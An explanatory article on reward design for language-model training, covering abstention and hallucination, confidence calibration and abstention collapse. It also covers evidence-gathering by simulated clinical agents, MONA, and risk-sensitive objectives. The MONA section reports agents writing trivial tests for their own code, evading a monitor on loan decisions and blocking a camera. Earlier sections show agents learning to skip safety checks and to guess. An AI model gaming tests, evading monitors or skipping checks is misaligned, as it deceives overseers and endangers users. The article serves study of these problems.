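A language model that is unsure of an answer can guess or *abstain*, for example by replying "I don't know". This is probably the simplest gamble such a model takes, and researchers can measure it by counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model has a probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is

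q − λ(1 − q)

This is positive when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ), the indifference point for this reward. The table shows the expected score from answering three questions of different difficulty.

| Penalty λ | Answer if the chance of being right is above | 30% chance | 60% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

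When wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is always better than abstaining, which earns nothing. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 attempts.

### How benchmarks reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that right-or-wrong scoring sustains *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements. They trace the errors to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. The researchers expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once.

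Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions. But developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

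*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column shows their results with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
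| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it makes almost four times as many mistakes as GPT-5-mini. A penalty of 0.1 points per mistake would reverse the order. When both models were told that mistakes carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's additional answers were right.

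Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four frontier models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who ranks methods by accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the same safeguard raised the score by 7 to 23 points per 100 questions. In another test, the instructions stated the penalty, and the models abstained more when it was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

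These tests used finished models, so they show that common benchmarks reward guessing but not how much of the models' guessing those benchmarks cause. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so a lower benchmark score doesn't always prevent a release. Training experiments give more direct evidence of how scoring affects guessing.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer each question and state its confidence c, a number from 0 to 1. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

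correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a stated confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the average reward simplifies to

q² − (c − q)²

The second term is zero only when c equals q, so the model's expected reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. The remaining reward, q², rises with q, so the model also does better by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model gets 0.36 on average by stating 60% confidence and 0.20 by claiming certainty. It gets nothing for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

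The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 63.0% when the reward depended only on correctness. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the correctness-only reward, the same gap as for a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims certainty.

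On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after correctness-only training and 0.21 after RLCR. Rewarding only correctness made the model's confidence less reliable on unfamiliar tasks, while RLCR made it more reliable but still far from accurate.

The weight on the squared error matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a range of rewards. The table shows its accuracy on questions like those in the RLCR experiment.

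| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the squared error counts double, an honest attempt with probability q of being right earns q(2q − 1) on average, which is negative when q is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions. Tan and colleagues found replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 at the end of training. Compared with the correctness-only reward, this reward lowered accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones.

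The same incentive had very different effects on mathematics problems. On one set, doubling the squared error barely changed accuracy, even on hard problems that the model solved less than a third of the time. On another, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level, including easy problems that the model trained only on correctness solved 53% of the time. The formula therefore identifies rewards that can make a model give up, but doesn't predict when training will make it do so.

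Among the rewards compared here that give a model no reason to give up, the correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident models. It neither rewards nor corrects overconfidence, because it stays the same whatever confidence the model states.

### Stating the required confidence in the question

Some users need near-certainty and others just want a best guess, so no single penalty suits everyone. Kalai and colleagues (2025) proposed stating the required confidence in the question. For example, the instructions could ask the model to answer only if it is more than 90% sure, with a 9-point penalty for mistakes.

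He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow instructions to answer only when its confidence is above a stated target. For a target p, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses p/(1 − p) and abstaining earns 0, so answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right is above p. An earlier method used these rewards with GRPO, but the target had almost no effect on its model's behaviour, mainly because GRPO's scaling removes the effect of the penalty's size in most groups of attempts. He, He and colleagues left that scaling out.

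Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematical and factual questions with targets from 0 to 90%, then tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A model trained only for correctness hardly changed its behaviour. When the model trained with targets had to answer every question, it was only slightly less accurate than the correctness-only model, at 57.4% compared with 58.2%.

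The model also chose sensibly when to abstain. On competition mathematics, raising the target removed wrong answers much faster than right ones. But it fell short of the highest targets, and it did badly on obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, its accuracy on the questions it answered averaged 38 percentage points below the target, almost the same as the correctness-only model's 39.

### Abstaining on questions the model can answer

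Any reward that makes abstaining worthwhile may also lead a model to abstain too often. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled a model's answers to questions on which it had abstained. The model was usually wrong on many of these questions, but it was right more than half the time on some and almost always right on a few.

Their remedy sets the reward for abstaining according to the other attempts at the same question. If four other attempts give an answer, the reward for abstaining under the default settings is about -0.47 when all four are right, about 0.47 when all four are wrong, and 0 when they split evenly. Together with an extra penalty for confident mistakes, this made the answers more accurate and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 31% across two models and three question sets. However, if every attempt abstains, there are no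 answers to judge, and the model learns nothing from that question.

### How training can collapse into abstention

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model can end up in this position on almost every question.

Suppose the penalty is 3. The model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Answering an easy question earns 0.6 on average, and answering a hard one loses 2.2. The best policy answers only the easy questions and earns 0.3 per question overall. But a model that answers everything loses 0.8 per question, so training first pushes it towards abstaining.

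If the model could adjust its behaviour on each question separately, it would stop answering only the hard ones. In practice, the same network handles all the questions, so learning to abstain on hard questions can also make it abstain on easy ones. In the extreme case, the model answers every question with the same probability s. Its tendency to answer is then pushed up or down by

s(1 − s) × [average score from answering + β(v₀ − v)]

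Here v is the log-odds of answering, ln(s/(1 − s)), and v₀ is its value at the start of training. The β term comes from a *KL penalty*, which developers often add to keep a model close to its starting point. As the model drifts further, β(v₀ − v) grows, so we might expect the penalty to stop the drift.

It fails because s(1 − s) multiplies both terms. The table starts with a model that answers 90% of the time and uses a β of 0.01.

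| Chance of answering | Average reward | Push towards abstaining | Pull back from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.72 | 0.072 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.40 | 0.200 | 0.0055 |
| 10% | −0.08 | 0.072 | 0.0040 |
| 1% | −0.008 | 0.0079 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1% | −0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |

As the model stops answering, both forces weaken and it gets stuck, because it answers so rarely that it has almost no chance to learn that answering easy questions is worthwhile. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.72 to nearly 0. A developer who watches only the reward would see steady improvement, even though the best policy would earn 0.3.

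A real model can partly tell easy questions from hard ones, so it may eventually recover. But Che and colleagues prove that recovery can take an extremely long time if the signal separating the questions has a limited range.

The researchers tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of trivia questions on which answering everything loses points. The model's first token determined whether it answered or refused. On 500 other questions that the model could answer well, its median chance of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

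In a control experiment that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median chance of answering stayed at 100%. This is strong evidence that penalties on hard questions stopped the model from answering easy ones. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps and did not start again for about 6,000 steps.

Their repair is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and a separate rule discards low-confidence answers when people use the model. The training reward is

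α × correct + 1 − (c − correct)²

with α greater than 1. Setting α to 1 gives the RLCR reward plus a constant. With honest confidence, improving the chance of being right from 0 to 10% then adds only 0.01 to the average reward. With α set to 2, as in the experiments, the same improvement adds 0.11, so the model has a clearer reason to keep trying hard questions.

With this reward, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of answerable questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. The larger model reached 94% accuracy and gave an answer 98% of the time. In these runs, a simple classifier read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they don't show that the reward works when the model states its confidence in words. RLCR did train models to state their confidence in words, but with the lower weight on correctness.

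A reward that penalises mistakes can cause the collapse only if answering every question in the mix would lose points overall. Che and colleagues suggest that earlier projects with a penalty of 1 avoided it because their questions were easier for the model. The model trained by He and colleagues also kept answering, possibly because its training included targets at or near zero, for which answering is almost always the better choice.

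### Why a larger prize doesn't discourage guessing

Being right, abstaining and being wrong correspond to arriving, staying parked and crashing in the self-driving example. The same formula gives the indifference point, which is the chance of being right at which guessing and abstaining earn the same on average. If being wrong earns the same as abstaining, that chance is zero whether a right answer earns 1 point or 100. If mistakes carry a penalty, a larger reward for being right makes guessing more attractive. With a penalty of 3, raising the reward from 1 to 3 lowers the required chance of being right from 75% to 50%.

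A designer who wants fewer guesses therefore has to widen the gap in score between abstaining and being wrong, relative to the gain from being right. Penalizing mistakes and giving credit for abstaining both do this. Kalai and colleagues point out that giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for a mistake sets the same 75% confidence threshold as a 3-point penalty.

Multiplying all three rewards by the same factor leaves the threshold unchanged, but it can affect whether a model learns to follow that threshold. For a target of 90%, He and colleagues gradually reduced the reward for a right answer from 1 to 0.1 and the penalty from 9 to 0.9. When they used the smaller values from the start, the model hardly distinguished between targets. When they used the larger values throughout, it distinguished between them, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply during training.

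## Whether agents gather evidence before they act

Some agents can ask a question, run a search or do a test instead of guessing or abstaining. Each check usually carries a small penalty, but it improves the result only when the answer changes the agent's decision. Such cases may be rare, so an agent that learns from final scores can easily learn to skip the check.

### When skipping a check raises the score

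Suppose an agent handles requests for repeat prescriptions. One patient in fifty has a kidney problem that makes the usual dose unsafe. The agent can check for the problem by asking a question, which deducts 0.03 points from its score, and a safe decision earns 1 point. The table shows the average score under two scoring rules, which differ only in the points given for an unsafe dose.

| Score for an unsafe dose | Always ask | Never ask |
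|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| −1 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

In the first row, skipping the question raises the average score, although every patient with the problem then gets an unsafe dose. Asking raises the average score only if an unsafe dose scores more than 1.5 points below a safe one (the 0.03 penalty for asking divided by the 1/50 chance that a patient has the problem).

In the second row, asking is better on average, but GRPO can still train the agent not to ask. Suppose half the attempts in each group ask and the attempts are otherwise identical. Asking always scores 0.97, while skipping scores 1 for a healthy patient and −1 for a patient with the problem. The gap between asking and skipping is about 66 times as large for the patient with the problem, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so every attempt gets an advantage of +1 or −1 in both groups. Forty-nine groups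 in fifty therefore push the agent towards skipping, and one pushes equally hard towards asking. Without the division, the one large gap would outweigh the forty-nine small ones combined.

Longer conversations also make credit assignment harder, because the final score doesn't show which of several questions revealed the danger. A lucky guess scores higher than a careful answer because it avoids the penalty for asking. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, workers neglect a task because nobody measures it, but an agent may fail to learn to check even when the final score includes the full value of checking.

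### Three simulated clinical tasks

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested whether agents gather evidence before they act, using MedGemma, a medical language model with 4 billion parameters. They built three simulated tasks: reviewing repeat prescriptions, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and setting the dose of a blood thinner. Each patient has a hidden condition and a set of yes-or-no findings, which the agent can ask about one at a time. The reward is the value of the final decision minus 0.03 per question, so a decision worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81. Because they wrote all the rules, they could calculate the best policy exactly.

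They compared GRPO on this reward alone with a version that added credit for informative questions. After each answer, a program updates the probabilities of the possible hidden conditions and measures the remaining uncertainty as entropy. The agent earns a weight λ times the reduction in entropy, so it gets nothing for repeating a question. Over an episode, these credits add up to λ times the total drop in uncertainty. This resembles potential-based shaping without the correction that sets the final potential to zero, so it changes the goal by also rewarding the agent for finishing well informed. The researchers removed this credit when they tested the models.

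The table shows the results for chest and abdominal pain, with λ set to 0.2. A case counts as "solved" if at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the best policy's reward. The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs.

| Training | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | High-risk cases solved | Moderate-risk cases solved | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 50% | 26% | 2.5 |
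| Final reward only | 0.285 ± 0.027 | 0.098 ± 0.037 | 33% ± 29 | 38% ± 18 | 1.8 ± 0.1 |
| With credit for questions | 0.313 ± 0.024 | 0.157 ± 0.057 | 50% ± 0 | 67% ± 10 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |

After training on the final reward alone, the agent earned a higher average reward but asked fewer questions, although the best policy asks about 3.9. About 0.02 of the 0.034 improvement came from fewer penalties for asking questions. In one high-risk case, the best policy asks four questions, orders emergency treatment and earns 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient, earning 0.17.

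The strongest evidence for question credit comes from the 35 moderate-risk cases, where the share solved rose from 38% to 67%. The gain in average reward is only about as large as the variation between runs. The high-risk results are much weaker evidence because the 60 test cases included only two high-risk patients. The 33% in the table means that two training runs each solved one of those cases and the third solved neither. Even with question credit, the agent asked far fewer questions than the best policy.

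Murphy and Saenz also tried updating the model separately for gathering information and for making the decision. After 40 training steps, this version solved both high-risk cases and earned a reward of 0.248 on them, but they had picked that checkpoint by looking at the test cases. By step 60, the reward on high-risk cases had fallen back to 0.158, and the agent was asking 5.0 questions per case. It had become inefficient with low-risk patients, for whom the share of solved cases fell from 48% to 4% in the checkpoint analysis.

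### How much to pay for a question

In the dosing task, a useful question reduces uncertainty by about 0.33 nats (a unit of entropy), so it earns a credit of roughly 0.33 × λ. The best policy asks about 2.8 questions.

| Weight λ | Credit for a useful question | Average questions | Episodes with one question | Average reward | Reward when clot risk is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 | 0.396 |
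| 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 | 0.627 |
| 0.03 | 0.010 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 | 0.825 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 | 0.446 |

When the credit for a question is below the 0.03 penalty for asking it, the agent nearly always stops after one question. At λ = 0.2, a useful question earns more than twice the penalty, so the agent gains reward by reducing uncertainty even when the answer can't change the treatment.

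Murphy and Saenz consider λ = 0.1 the best calibrated because it brings the average number of questions close to the best policy's. But 62% of those episodes stopped after one question, so the others must have averaged about 5.4. The agent was probably still asking too few questions in many cases and too many in others.

The policies that asked least also earned the most reward. The task leaves little room for improvement, since the best policy earns only 0.075 more than always giving the best single treatment. The high reward on high-risk patients is also misleading. Murphy and Saenz found that the model treated aggressively on little information, which happens to suit patients with a high clot risk. The test included only six such patients, and each setting had one training run.

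### Losing a careful habit

For repeat prescriptions, the researchers first trained the model on example conversations that followed a careful procedure, and then applied GRPO.

| Training | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| Examples | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Examples, then final reward only | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Examples, then question credit | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

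The examples made the model more careful, but GRPO undid most of that. Training on the final reward raised the average reward by 0.113 points. Asking 1.5 fewer questions accounts for only 0.045 of those points, although Murphy and Saenz attribute the gain to it. The rest must have come from higher-scoring decisions, presumably on the common, lower-risk cases.

All three trained models solved each of the seven high-risk cases at least once in 12 attempts. This standard is easy to meet, because a model that succeeds on one attempt in five has a 93% chance of at least one success in 12.

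Training with question credit also failed to make up for a shortage of high-risk examples. For the chest and abdominal pain task, the researchers kept only 30% of the usual high-risk cases in the examples, then tested the model on 200 patients, 14 of them high-risk. Adding GRPO with question credit raised the reward on high-risk cases from −0.285 to 0.092, but the share solved fell from 100% to 14%, and the average reward over all patients fell from 0.337 to 0.236. When the examples contained no high-risk cases, the model never chose emergency treatment, so GRPO would have had no successful attempts to reinforce.

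These simulations have exact answers and no ambiguous symptoms or conflicting records. The researchers chose the value of each decision, tested one small model, and repeated only the main comparison on chest and abdominal pain. The results show how rewards can change information gathering, but they don't establish how a clinical agent would perform with real patients.

### Rewarding the decision to continue

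Agents outside medicine also commit to answers too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study called SeekBench in which search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of the attempts examined. That figure alone doesn't show that the training caused the early answers.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. Its agents look for hidden objects, solve visual puzzles and carry out tasks in simulated kitchens. In one task, an agent lifts cups to find an object. If two cups remain, a guess has an even chance of being right. A final reward would give a lucky guess full credit, but the paper's method, RLVB, scores any guess at this point at about −7 and lifting another cup at about 0. The training simulator has the rules built in, so it can calculate which answers the evidence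 still allows.

They trained three models and tested each on three sets of tasks. On average, GRPO with only a final reward lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, and PPO, which uses a second network to estimate future rewards, lowered it by 5.1 points. RLVB raised accuracy by 17.1 points. The share of episodes in which the agent answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51% on the hidden-object games, from 0.4% to 12% on the puzzles, and from 36% to 74% in the kitchens.

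The agents also wrote down which answers they thought were still possible. Before training, they often listed several and then committed to one anyway. RLVB mostly stopped this, although the lists did not become consistently more accurate. Rewarding only the accuracy of the lists brought no gain in the one model tested, so the improvement seems to come from rewarding the decision to continue or stop.

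Besides changing the reward, RLVB compares several possible actions at the same point in an episode, and during training it sometimes replaces the agent's action with one chosen by a teacher that knows the exact probabilities. The trained agents still investigated inefficiently. On the puzzles, the teacher needs 14.7 moves on average, while the agents used 29 to 34 of the 35 allowed and still gave 84% to 90% of their answers too early.

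Most real tasks have no simulator that can calculate these probabilities. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model list the relevant evidence and intermediate goals for each type of task before training. The agent earns credit for steps that satisfy items on the list, with an extra reward the first time it satisfies each one, and loses credit for invalid actions. They combine this credit with the final result. In a sample from early training, 96.5% of attempts failed, but 72.2% of the actions in those failures gave useful information about what worked. With one of the models they trained, the method scored 6.0% to 12.6% higher than the comparison methods on an online shopping benchmark. Its value depends on the list, since the agent gets no credit for finding useful evidence that the list omits.

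### Withholding credit from bad steps

A developer can also leave the final reward unchanged and correct the credit each step receives. If an agent repeats a failed search several times and eventually finds the right answer, GRPO makes the repeated searches more likely along with the useful ones.

*Intern-S2-Preview* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a report on a model for scientific work, describes a way to prevent this. A program flags messages with errors such as malformed output, invalid or repeated tool calls, and running into a session limit, then multiplies each flagged message's credit, or advantage, by a weight between −1 and 1. If a successful attempt has an advantage of +1.73, a weight of 0 removes the flagged message's credit and a weight of −0.5 changes it to about −0.87, while the rest of the attempt keeps +1.73. The rule applies only to successful attempts, because the steps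 in failed attempts already have negative advantages.

The laboratory used this control together with many other training changes. Rewards rose or recovered over 160 training steps on software, terminal and general tasks, but these results don't show how much the control contributed.

Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *C3*, test a similar correction separately. In one PPO run, 29% of the tokens in steps that a detector had flagged as bad had positive advantages. Their rule changes each of these advantages to

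−(confidence × severity × original advantage)

Confidence is the average probability the model gave to the tokens in the action. An exact repeat of a search has severity 1, and a near repeat has severity 0.5. If the original advantage is 0.5 and the confidence is 0.8, an exact repeat gets −0.4 and a near repeat −0.2. The correction is therefore strongest for bad habits that the model follows confidently.

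On seven sets of search questions, average accuracy was 47.8% with PPO alone, 47.1% with PPO and a separate reward penalty for bad steps, and 50.2% with PPO and C3. The penalty also raised the rate of repeated searches from 0.159% to 0.474%, while C3 lowered it to 0.064%. Jian and colleagues argue that a penalty in the reward can spread to other steps through PPO's estimates of future reward, whereas C3 changes only the flagged step. With GDPO, a variant of GRPO, C3 raised accuracy from 48.4% to 49.2%. On the shopping benchmark, C3 raised the best success rate during training from 67.4% to 70.8% with PPO and from 68.8% to 71.4% with GDPO.

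Fewer repeated searches can't directly explain the gain in accuracy. C3 eliminated about 50 of them across 51,713 questions, while accuracy on one of the seven question sets rose by 11.5 points, a net gain of more than 1,400 correct answers. That set accounts for about two-thirds of the average gain with PPO, yet its accuracy fell by 2.2 points when the researchers used C3 with GDPO. C3 may make training more stable in other ways, or the runs may have differed by chance. The published error ranges measure variation across repeated answers from the trained models, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

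Both detectors look for errors in what the agent did, so when an agent fails to ask about a patient's kidneys, there is no bad question to flag. A detector would have to flag the final decision as too early, and for that it would need information about what evidence the decision required.

### Approval without later outcomes

*MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) goes further and stops later results from affecting the credit for earlier steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, it gets only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. An agent can therefore learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

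The method is meant to prevent multi-step exploits. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough and trivial tests both earn 1 point if correct. The program then earns an average of 0.6 with thorough tests and 0.95 with trivial ones, because trivial tests are easier to pass.

| Tests | Credit for writing them in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|
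| Thorough | 1.6 | 1 |
| Trivial | 1.95 | 1 |

Ordinary training rewards the agent for writing tests that its own later work will easily pass. MONA removes this incentive, even if the overseer can't tell trivial tests from thorough ones.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model, training it ten times under each method with the same rewards. The ordinary agents learned to write overly simple tests, and their programs scored well on those tests but badly on separate, high-quality ones. The MONA agents received less reward during training but wrote better programs. The researchers had prompted the model to start as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, and this prompt may have affected what the model explored.

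In a second experiment, ordinary training taught an agent to get around a monitor meant to keep prohibited information out of loan decisions, while MONA did not. A third experiment used a grid in which an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. Each block earns 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01, so an agent that obstructs the camera's view and pushes in two blocks scores 0.8 points more than one that pushes in a single block, even if this takes 20 extra moves. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, and the MONA agent did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this difference using PPO and began testing approval from learned models.

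MONA's protection depends on how the overseer forms its approval. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model complete the task after each step and used the resulting score as approval. The exploit returned because the agent learned to influence what the frozen model did. Estimating step scores by running a task to its end would undo much of MONA's protection for the same reason.

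MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step, such as writing a program that looks up the expected test answers. An agent can also gain reward by making a useless action look good to the overseer. A developer therefore has to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

The method may also reduce performance when the final reward is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. In the grid experiment, inaccurate approval made the one-step agent less reliable at the task. Planning a few moves ahead restored performance without the exploit, but planning further brought the exploit back. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025,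 because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' exploits.

Farquhar and colleagues did not test whether MONA makes agents gather enough evidence. In the prescription example, if an overseer always approved the kidney question, the agent would learn to ask it even if the answer rarely mattered. But if the overseer also approved pointless questions, the agent would learn to ask those too, and would not unlearn the habit even if it lowered the final score.

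## Training objectives that favour the best or the worst attempts

The training methods described so far mostly aim to raise an agent's average reward. A developer can instead keep every reward the same and train the agent to improve its best results, which can make it bolder, or its worst results, which can make it more cautious.

### One formula for boldness and caution

*Entropic risk* replaces the average reward with

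(1/β) × log E[exp(βr)]

where r is the reward for an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and β sets the attitude to risk. A positive β gives extra weight to high rewards, and a negative β gives extra weight to low ones. The table compares a sure reward of 0.5 with a coin flip between 0 and 1.

| β | Sure 0.5 | Coin flip | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.72 | coin flip |
| near 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither |
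| −2 | 0.5 | 0.28 | sure reward |

With β = 2, for example, exp(βr) is 1 for tails and 7.39 for heads. The average is 4.19, its logarithm is 1.43, and dividing that by β gives 0.72.

*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes this value as a *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed reward an agent would value as much as the gamble. It approaches the best possible reward as β becomes very large and the worst possible reward as β becomes very negative. If returns follow a normal distribution, it equals their average plus β/2 times their variance.

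Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change which policy has the highest average, but it makes an agent with a fixed β more sensitive to risk. With β = −2, a coin flip between 0 and 10 is worth only 0.35 to the agent, hardly more than one between 0 and 1.

### Training for the best of several attempts

A developer who can check answers automatically, for instance by running tests on code, may need only one good attempt out of many, and can then train the model on the best score among k attempts. If k is 2, a guaranteed score of 0.5 is still worth 0.5, but a coin flip between 0 and 1 is worth 0.75, because at least one of two flips succeeds three times in four. Even a 30% chance of scoring 1 is worth 0.51, slightly more than the guaranteed 0.5.

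*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that aims at a point on a line, with its attempts scattering around that point. The reward rises up to the position 1 and drops to zero beyond it. As k grows, the best aim moves closer to 1, because more attempts can overshoot as long as one lands just short of it.

One training method gives each attempt credit for how much it raises the best score in small subsets of k attempts from the group. With four attempts and k = 2, a correct attempt gets full credit if the other three are wrong, two-thirds if one other is right, and none if all four are right.

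When answers are either right or wrong, training for the best attempt never favours a less reliable method on a particular question. But a model often can't tell which method a question needs. Suppose method A solves 60% of questions, method B solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell which questions are which. The last column shows entropic risk calculated for each question and then averaged.

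| Policy | Average score | Best of two attempts | Entropic risk with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Choose A or B at random | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Ordinary training favours using A every time, while both of the other objectives favour keeping B in use.

They also give more weight to questions the model usually gets wrong. The next table shows how much a small increase in the chance of success raises each objective, compared with 1 for ordinary training.

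| Current chance of success | β = 2 | Best of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.95 | 3.83 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.47 | almost 0 |

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar shift in GRPO, from questions of medium difficulty when training for single attempts to harder ones when training for the best attempt. This shift can lower the success rate of single attempts. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that because one network handles every question, changes that help with hard questions can worsen its answers to others.

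### Risk-Sensitive GRPO

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use entropic risk with a positive β. Their method, Risk-Sensitive GRPO, changes only the advantage of each attempt, which becomes

(1/β) × [exp(βr) / (group average of exp(βr)) − 1]

Risk-seeking training aims to help a pretrained model move away from a habit that works fairly well. Suppose a model chooses an action worth 0.6 on 90% of attempts, one worth 0 on 9%, and the best action, worth 1, on 1%. The average reward is 0.55, so ordinary training gives the best action an advantage of 0.45 and the habitual one only 0.05. But the habitual action occurs 90 times as often, so training reinforces it more overall, and the chance of the best action falls. Under the risk-seeking objective with β = 8, the best action has an advantage of 2.55 and the habitual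 one a slightly negative advantage, so the chance of the best action rises.

Jiang and colleagues found this pattern in a test with 100 actions, where the model started by strongly favouring an action near a peak with a reward of 0.6. With a β below 4 it stayed near that peak, and with a β of 4 or more it found the action with a reward of 1. Each action always gave the same reward, so the best policy was the same for every β. Risk-seeking training made that policy easier to find, although a very large β slowed learning.

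The table below compares ordinary training with training that favours the best attempts. "Many" means at least one success in 16 attempts for the best-of-eight experiments and in 32 attempts for Risk-Sensitive GRPO.

| Task and model | Method | One attempt, ordinary | One attempt, new method | Many attempts, ordinary | Many attempts, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Gemma2-9B | best of eight | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
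| Coding, Gemma2-9B | best of eight | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Visual puzzles, Gemma2-9B | best of eight | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Risk-Sensitive GRPO | 21.4% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Risk-Sensitive GRPO | 26.6% | 28.6% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
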